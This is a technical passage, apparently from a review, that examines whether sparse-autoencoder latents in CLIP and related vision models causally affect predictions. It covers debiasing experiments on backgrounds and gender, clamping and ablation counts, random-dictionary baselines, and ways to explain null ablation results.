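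| Removal | KL divergence | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing the latents | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection, decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection, encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |

Projecting out the decoder directions removed slightly less gender bias than zeroing the latents did, so projection isn't always the stronger intervention. But it preserved much more information about hair colour, for which the AUROC after zeroing was close to chance. Zeroing used the SAE's reconstruction, while projection edited the original embedding, so the loss of hair information may come from discarding the reconstruction error and not from zeroing the latents.

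The last row uses the directions the SAE uses to compute its activations from the embedding, and these removed the most bias. They can differ from the decoder directions, which the SAE uses to rebuild the embedding. A latent's decoder direction may therefore not fully show where CLIP's embedding carries gender.

In both projection rows, a classifier trained on the gender labels combined the selected latents into a single direction, so neither row shows the effect of an individual latent. DIAL's larger gains from projection do not isolate individual latents either, because the edit also changes the contributions of unselected latents. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension from the same flagged images would show whether the choice of latents matters.

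### Searching for faces

DIAL also reduced demographic skew in image search. Yalavarthi and colleagues searched FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, with text queries and looked at the top 1,000 results. For each group g, let p_g be its share of the results and q_g its share if all groups were equally common. The measure is

MaxSkew = max over g of ln(p_g / q_g)

| Attribute | Unmodified ViT-L/14 | DIAL |
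|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Gender | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Ethnicity | 0.61 | 0.32 |

For a single query, a gender skew of 0.30 means about 67% of the results show one gender, and 0.11 means about 56%. The age figures are harder to interpret because FairFace has many more people in their twenties than over seventy, so even a random selection would be skewed by age. A random selection would have almost no gender skew, so a low gender skew doesn't show that the results still matched the queries, and the paper doesn't report whether they did.

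An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, got comparable reductions by changing only one latent per gender. For each gender, they looked for latents active on at least 90% of its images but not of the other gender's, and chose the one with the highest average activation. This step needs gender labels. They then set both latents to zero, or in some cases to a negative value, and mixed the resulting reconstruction with the original embedding.

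With a version of ViT-L/14, the gender skew fell from 0.300 to 0.112 for queries based on stereotypes and from 0.315 to 0.204 for occupations. With ViT-B/16, it fell for occupations but not for activities, where it went from 0.198 to 0.200. Because the edit changes so few latents, these results are better evidence than DIAL's that particular latents affect search results. But the comparison doesn't include the reconstruction with both latents left on, so some of the reduction may come from the reconstruction itself.

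### Does a better SAE remove bias better?

DIAL's main results use a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested sets of latents so that it can reconstruct an embedding from a few of them or from many. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew et al., 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the SAE's reconstructions and the original embeddings. That is an angle of about 8 degrees, which could still matter when two class prompts have similar embeddings.

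Yalavarthi and colleagues also compared SAEs with different reconstruction losses on Waterbirds. They don't name the SAEs in that comparison, but two rows match accuracies they report elsewhere for a BatchTopK SAE and for an SAE trained on Waterbirds. The remaining row is probably for a Matryoshka SAE.

| SAE | Reconstruction loss | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 83.72% | 31.93% |
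| BatchTopK | 0.44 | 71.98% | 41.51% |
| Trained on Waterbirds | 0.075 | 75.2% | 49.31% |
| Probably Matryoshka | 0.019 | 81.98% | 68.51% |

Accuracy improves as the loss falls, but the SAEs also differ in design or training data. For example, the Waterbirds SAE was trained on only about 4,600 images, so it could have learned worse latents as well as worse reconstructions. The BatchTopK SAE has the same loss of 0.44 in the corresponding comparison for CelebA, so the researchers probably measured the loss once on other images, and it may not match the error on photographs of birds.

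After average accuracy drops to 71.98%, the errors seem to be concentrated in one group of landbirds. The worst-group accuracy of 41.51% matches 936 correct classifications out of 2,255 landbirds, which leaves 1,319 errors. If the average counts images equally, there are about 1,623 errors in total. CLIP seems to have started classifying most of these landbirds as waterbirds while doing well on the other groups. Either a poor reconstruction or projecting out the wrong directions could cause this shift.

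On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed between 84.44% and 84.71% across three SAEs, and the one with a reconstruction loss of 0.44 had the highest average. A high reconstruction loss therefore doesn't always make DIAL fail. The paper has no baseline that classifies images from each intact reconstruction, which would show how much of the accuracy drop on Waterbirds occurs before DIAL removes anything.

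### Removing background directions without an SAE

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, did include that baseline. They used singular value decomposition, rather than an SAE, to find the 50 directions that capture most of the variation in a set of CLIP embeddings. They rotated these directions so that each image has large coefficients on only a few. The directions stay perpendicular, so zeroing and projection are equivalent here.

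To find background directions on Waterbirds, they matched each direction to descriptions such as "a landbird with a water background". They treated a direction as spurious if its best matches shared a background but named different birds. On CelebA the spurious attribute was eyeglasses, not gender, so those results aren't comparable with DIAL's.

| Embedding | Waterbirds, average / worst group | CelebA, average / worst group |
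|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% / 38.1% | 81.2% / 74.2% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 directions | 85.5% / 39.0% | 78.1% / 74.9% |
| Rebuilt without spurious directions | 89.6% / 60.7% | 82.6% / 75.1% |

On Waterbirds, reconstruction accounts for 0.9 of the 22.6 points gained in the worst group, so nearly all of the gain comes from removing the selected directions. This is good evidence that those directions jointly affect CLIP's predictions, but Zhao and colleagues don't report a control that removes random directions, so removing others might have helped too. They list 4,795 Waterbirds images, which is the size of the training set. If they tested on it, the rare groups barely affect the average. On CelebA, reconstruction alone accounts for 0.7 of the 0.9 points gained.

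They report a larger relative gain on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in which location is a spurious feature. Accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8% after they removed location directions, although reconstruction alone had lowered it to 3.83%. But recall averaged over the 182 classes was 0.006. A classifier that always predicted the same class would score about 0.0055, so the higher accuracy could simply mean that CLIP predicted one common class more often.

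### A small study of sexual objectification

*Part 1: Enhancing Inner Alignment in CLIP Vision Transformers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies SAEs to a different bias. Its authors suspect that CLIP attends too much to the bust in photographs of partly clothed women. They used 280 images, half showing women partly clothed and half showing the same women in a shirt, and trained nine SAEs on activations from the last three layers.

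The post presents ablation as the way to test whether the latents cause the bias, but reports no ablation results. It reports that activations differ between the two sets of images, with a p-value of about one in a billion for one SAE. It calls the effect size of 0.516 large, but that number appears to be the probability that an activation from one set exceeds one from the other, where 0.5 means no difference. Inserting the SAEs changed the cosine similarity between images and text by about 0.004 on average, but this measures the effect of reconstruction, not of any feature linked to objectification.

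## What share of discovered features changes the output

Most of the experiments so far ablated latents that researchers had already flagged as suspicious. These tests can show that particular features affect a prediction, but not how common such features are among the tens of thousands in a dictionary. Estimating their share requires testing the whole dictionary or a random sample of it, and the result depends heavily on what counts as an effect.

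### Defining the share

Take one classifier and one set of images. Let m(i) be the lead of the predicted class over its nearest rival on image i, and let m₋ⱼ(i) be the lead of that same class after zeroing latent j. The latent's effect on the image is

Δⱼ(i) = m(i) − m₋ⱼ(i)

Let Eⱼ be the average size of Δⱼ(i), ignoring its sign, over the images on which the latent is active. With a threshold τ, the share is

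share = (number of latents with Eⱼ > τ) / (number of latents counted)

A stricter version counts only latents whose removal flips some minimum number of predictions.

Suppose an SAE has just eight latents, and an experimenter zeroes each one alone on 100 photographs of birds. These numbers are invented:

| Latent | Images where active | Average effect on the lead, text prompts | Flips, text prompts | Flips, linear probe |
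|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land background | 50 | 0.40 | 6 | 20 |
| Water background | 50 | 0.30 | 2 | 15 |
| Beak | 80 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Lettering | 4 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Watermark | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue tint | 90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Car wheel | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Six of the eight latents are ever active, and all six have some effect on the lead with text prompts, so the share among active latents is 100% with τ at zero. With τ at 0.1, it is 67%. Of all eight latents, 50% cause at least one flip and 13% cause at least five. With the probe, 50% also cause at least one flip, but these include the watermark latent instead of the lettering latent. Clamping the latents at a high value might add the face and car wheel latents to the count, although no photograph in the set activates them.

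The denominator matters even more in a real dictionary, because most latents are inactive on any one image. ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens (49 patches and a class token), so a Top-K SAE with 64 active latents per token can activate at most 3,200 different latents on an image, or 6.5% of a dictionary of 49,152. Ablating the rest can't change that image's prediction. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active latents on a typical patch with their vanilla SAEs, so the share for those SAEs under the same counting rule could be much higher on the same encoder.

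### Latents that change the output when forced on

Joseph and colleagues did count latents in bulk, but by clamping them. They sampled 12,000 latents from a vanilla SAE on layer 11, the last layer of their encoder, and clamped each one at 150. Instead of a few classes, they used a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and recorded the probability that CLIP gave each word before and after. If p is a word's probability before clamping and p̃ its probability after, a latent's steerability is

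S = average over images of Σ (p̃ − p)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If clamping moves all the probability onto n words in equal parts, and these words had almost none before, they contribute n × (1/n)² = 1/n to the sum. A latent that always produces one word scores about 1, and a latent that produces ten words equally scores about 0.1.

With a threshold of 0.10, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these (0.8% of the sample), including one for dragons, pushed all the probability onto one word. Another latent, labeled "apache", spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

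The score also rises when words lose probability. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 on every image, and clamping a latent spreads all the probability evenly over the 5,000 words. The drop in the probability of "dog" alone adds about 0.4² = 0.16 to the score, so the latent passes the threshold without promoting any concept. The 1,322 latents may include some that only disrupt the original prediction.

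A more basic problem is that we can learn almost nothing about real images from this count. Only LayerNorm and a projection follow layer 11, and clamping replaces the vector x with x + (150 − a)v, where a is the latent's activation and v is its direction. Once the added vector is much longer than x, LayerNorm returns nearly the same vector for every image, which would explain why values above 150 had no further effect. The score then depends mainly on the latent's direction and the vocabulary, much like the logit lens, and hardly at all on how active the latent is in real photographs.

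The count can also miss latents that matter. One latent promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", with no single word dominating, and Joseph and colleagues suspect that its true concept wasn't in the vocabulary. Such a latent could still affect a choice between two kinds of bird.

They also compared latents with neurons, using a quarter of each. The neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words and the latents to about 550. But a quarter of the neurons is 192, so that is about one word for every four neurons and one for every 22 latents. The dictionary covers more words because it has 64 times as many latents as there are neurons.

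Clamping random directions at 150 would be a useful control. CLIP's temperature constant multiplies cosines by about 100 before the softmax, so a word whose cosine is 0.03 higher than another's gets about 20 times the other's probability. Many random directions could therefore concentrate the probability on a few words. If 8% of random directions passed the threshold, an 11% share for trained latents would be much less impressive.

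### Rare effects and group effects

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) measured the second-order effects of neurons at their natural activations. A neuron's second-order effect is the part of its influence that passes through later attention heads and then directly to the output. For each neuron, this effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images.

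An average over images can hide effects this rare. If removing a neuron changes the lead by 0.5 on 2% of images and not at all on the rest, the average is 0.01, the same as for the blue tint latent in the table, even though the neuron might determine the prediction on those few images. The researchers also found that one neuron often responds to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They used this to generate images that misled CLIP by including concepts it wrongly associates with another class. A count of features that matter should therefore report the largest effects as well as the average.

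PatchSAE, an SAE for CLIP's patch tokens that Lim, Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024, can be used to test how latents affect the classification of individual classes. Ro and colleagues describe the method as sorting latents by how active they are on a class and on the whole dataset, then ablating them to measure their influence on classification. This addresses the question more directly than clamping, because the latents keep their natural activations. But latents chosen for their activity on a class are more likely to affect the output, so the share of them that matter would overestimate the share for the whole dictionary.

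Ro and colleagues divided a whole dictionary into two groups by how much of the image each latent draws on, which they call information scope. They cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared where each latent was active in the region the crops share. A latent that responds to a beak should stay active on the beak. If its activation moves elsewhere although the pixels are identical, it must depend on the wider context. They called the stable latents local and the unstable ones global.

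They then removed each group's contribution from the patch tokens after the final layer and kept the rest of each vector, including the reconstruction error. They trained a new linear probe on the average of these tokens. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

| Encoder | Global latents | Nothing removed | Global removed | Local removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
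| ViT-L/14 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 10,445 of 32,768 | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

The global latents, between 15% and 32% of each dictionary, may still matter, because each probe learned its weights after the removal and could make up for what was missing. In the last row, accuracy rose after removing either group, although the two groups together make up the entire dictionary. The experiment measures whether enough information remains for a new classifier. Keeping the original probe and removing the same latents would show how much that probe relies on them.

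The share also depends on the task. For ViT-L/14, removing the local latents lowered the classification score by 2.5 percentage points but nearly halved the score for labelling every pixel of an image, from 26.7 to 13.9. For ordinary zero-shot classification, the share would be zero, because CLIP's image embedding comes from the class token alone and editing the patch tokens after the final layer can't change it.

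### Latents that do almost nothing when removed

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* provides a clear null result, though in a ConvNeXt network rather than CLIP. The network identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and the study uses an SAE with 8,192 latents on its final 7 × 7 grid of activations. The study selects eight latents for recognizable parts, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tests each on the 50 patches that activate it most.

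Blurring the three-by-three block of patches around the latent's strongest activation reduced the correct class's lead by 4.9 on average and flipped 22.0% of predictions. Blurring a random block reduced the lead by 1.1 and flipped 4.5%. But zeroing the latent everywhere in the grid reduced the lead by 0.11 and flipped no predictions.

The latents can affect the output without flipping predictions. Even reducing the lead by an average of 4.9 left most predictions unchanged, so most of these images must have had leads far too large for a reduction of 0.11 to change the prediction. Changes in the lead are more informative than flips. Zeroing a random latent never changed the lead by more than 0.003 on average, but zeroing seven of the eight chosen latents reduced it by more than 0.01. Four reduced it by more than 0.1, and one, which responds to Boeing 747s, reduced it by 0.35. The share of these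 latents that counts as affecting the output is therefore 88%, 50%, 13% or zero, depending on the threshold.

Blurring probably changes the output more than zeroing latents does because the classifier uses many latents at once. A blurred block can cover nearly a fifth of the picture, and it disturbs every latent that is active there. Later layers can't compensate for the zeroing, because only pooling and the classifier follow. The reconstruction error is also less likely to carry the missing effect, because the SAE explains 99.8% of the variance and the study measures the effects of zeroing against the intact reconstruction. However, the eight latents tested were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so they can't represent the other 8,184.

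Bal's toy network, which has 32 known features, gives a different kind of null result. Ablating the SAE latent that best matches a known feature has no effect if that latent never activates when the feature is present. Bal counts a feature as recovered if the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's true direction.

According to the abstract, up to 77% of recovered features are such inert latents. That figure comes from a deliberately poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 features that Bal matched to latents were inert. Only one of the 17 reached the 0.90 threshold. In a later run with fixed random seeds, the poor SAE recovered 18 features, and three were inert (17%). A well-trained SAE recovered all 22, and two were inert (9%). The change in denominator accounts for much of the difference between 77% and 17%.

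All five inert cases in the later run come from the opposite-signed pairs described earlier, so a count based on steering would include them but one based on ablation would not. Bal also tested 83 concepts in the language model GPT-2. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of these was inert. With so small a sample, the true inert share could be from under 1% to 58%.

Sometimes the classifier has no bias to explain. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to measure how well removing latents corrects a biased probe. Their score was

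(accuracy after removal − accuracy of the biased probe) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy of the biased probe)

They dropped this test because the three encoders, DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer they call ViT, did not seem to pick up the background correlation, which leaves the score's denominator close to zero. If the biased probe scored 90% and the unbiased one 91%, a random change of one point would move the score by a full unit. CLIP was not among the three, and the probe that Zhang and Ré trained on CLIP embeddings picked up the correlation strongly. The same benchmark can therefore give a large share for one encoder and an undefined share for another.

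### Explaining a null result

Suppose erasing the forest from a photograph of a duck reduces the lead of "landbird" by 1.0, but zeroing a latent named "forest" reduces it by only 0.05. Several explanations could account for this difference, and further tests could distinguish them.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't use the feature | Change the feature in the image and leave the rest alone | The latent's activation changes but the lead doesn't |
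| Several latents share the feature | Zero latents with similar directions or similar top images together | The lead changes much more than with equally active random latents |
| Later layers compensate | Zero the latent while holding later layers at their original outputs | The lead changes much more than in the ordinary ablation |
| The reconstruction error carries the feature | Train a classifier to detect the feature from the error alone, then remove the directions it uses | The classifier succeeds, and the removal changes the lead |
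| The latent has the wrong name | Add and remove the named feature in many images | The latent's activation hardly follows |

Editing the image should come first, because it can rule out the explanation that the classifier ignores the feature. The edit in the duck example already ruled this out, unless it also damaged the bird. Several of the other explanations can be true together. For example, zeroing four forest latents might reduce the lead by 0.5, and removing forest directions from the error might reduce it by another 0.3.

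To test whether later layers compensate for an edit to the class token, an experimenter can hold those layers at their original outputs, which leaves only the latent's direct effect. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the later layers must have offset it. An edit to the patches can reach the class token only through later attention, so in that case the experimenter must hold only the MLPs fixed and let attention respond. For an SAE on the final class token, compensation is impossible because no attention or MLP layers follow.

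Latents are usually named after the images or patches where they are most active, so a wrong name is easy to overlook. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the patch where a latent activates is often not what causes the activation, because attention has mixed information from the whole image into each patch token by the late layers. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), treats the latent's activation as the output and uses attribution to trace it back to patches of the original image.

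One CLIP latent, which the CaFE paper names "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. CaFE traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the latent activated only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. The paper tested the method by restoring patches to a blank image one at a time. Restoring the patches that CaFE ranked highest brought back a latent's activation faster than restoring the patches where the latent had been most active.

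Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer of ViT-L/14 by hand. Mismatches between where a latent activates and what causes it to activate were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. These are subjective judgements on a small sample, but they matter for research on backgrounds. Ro and colleagues found that global latents are most active on the unusually large patch tokens, which often lie in plain areas. A heat map could therefore make a latent for a face or a bird look like a background latent. If ablating it changed the prediction, a researcher might wrongly conclude that CLIP had used the background.

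A latent's name can also be too vague to show which images activate it. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a text description of a latent and two similar images, and asked which image activated the latent more. It was right 59% to 63% of the time on photographs of birds and cars, and 71% to 74% on ImageNet. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

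They then changed the latent's activation, kept the reconstruction error, and used a separate decoder to turn the edited patch tokens into an image. Showing the language model these edited images alongside real images with high and low activation raised accuracy to between 69% and 76%. Most of the improvement came from the real images. The edited images added at most 1.8 points and reduced accuracy in one of the eight comparisons. The encoders were DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Some of the errors may be the language model's own, but a count of "watermark" or "background" latents based only on text descriptions could still contain many mistakes.

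### What a random dictionary would score

The share of features that change the output also needs a baseline, because a dictionary could pass a causal test without having learned CLIP's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports such baselines for language models. One freezes the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains the rest of the SAE. Another freezes the SAE's encoder weights at random values. A third trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

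The causal test edits facts by replacing some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The goal is for the model to output Japan as the country of Paris but still output French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most sparsity levels. The third baseline scored about the same and reached 0.78 in one setting. SAEs with fixed random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and those with a fixed random encoder scored about 0.63.

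The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned component. The two stricter baselines did clearly worse than full training, though they still did well. The test also involves learning which latents to swap from a dictionary of more than 70,000, so it can combine many directions that mean little individually into a useful edit. A high score therefore shows that some combination of latents can control the output, but it doesn't show how many latents can do so alone.

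Li's comparison of matched latents in SigLIP was harder to pass by chance, since no pair passed when one of the SAEs had random directions. An estimate of the share of CLIP latents that change the output would be more convincing if their effects recurred after retraining and if few latents in an equally active random dictionary passed the same threshold.

Another experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows why the share of discovered features that change the output can differ from the share of all features that do. The experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all from the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. If SAEs on CLIP behave similarly, they may find latents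 for land and water but miss rare watermarks, which would then be left out of any count of the dictionary's features.

### The evidence for each category

None of the experiments described here gives the share of latents that matter among those for watermarks, written text, backgrounds or demographic traits. Dreyer and colleagues' failure cases come sorted by type but have no denominator, and Yalavarthi and colleagues did not publish how many latents flipped a prediction in DIAL+. The existing evidence supports more limited claims:

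| Category | Main causal evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and logos | Inserting a logo cost Kauffmann and colleagues' truck probe 4.5 points, and deleting ten feature maps removed the loss | A probe can depend on a logo. No experiment ablated a watermark latent |
| Written text | Zeroing 495 latents together raised Joseph and colleagues' accuracy on attacked images by 4 to 25 points | Some of these latents affect zero-shot predictions. How many is unknown |
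| Backgrounds | Removing background directions raised Zhao and colleagues' worst-group accuracy by about 22 points | The directions matter as a group. They came from a method other than an SAE |
| Demographic traits | Changing one latent per gender reduced gender skew in An and colleagues' image searches from 0.300 to 0.112 | Two latents probably affect search results. The reconstruction may account for part of the change |

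Joseph and colleagues selected the 495 latents in the written-text result, about 1% of the dictionary, so that figure doesn't measure the share of latents that changes the output. The demographic result is the most specific of the four because it involves only two latents. But An and colleagues chose them for how strongly they respond to one gender, so they are probably among the most influential gender latents in the dictionary and can't show how a typical one behaves.
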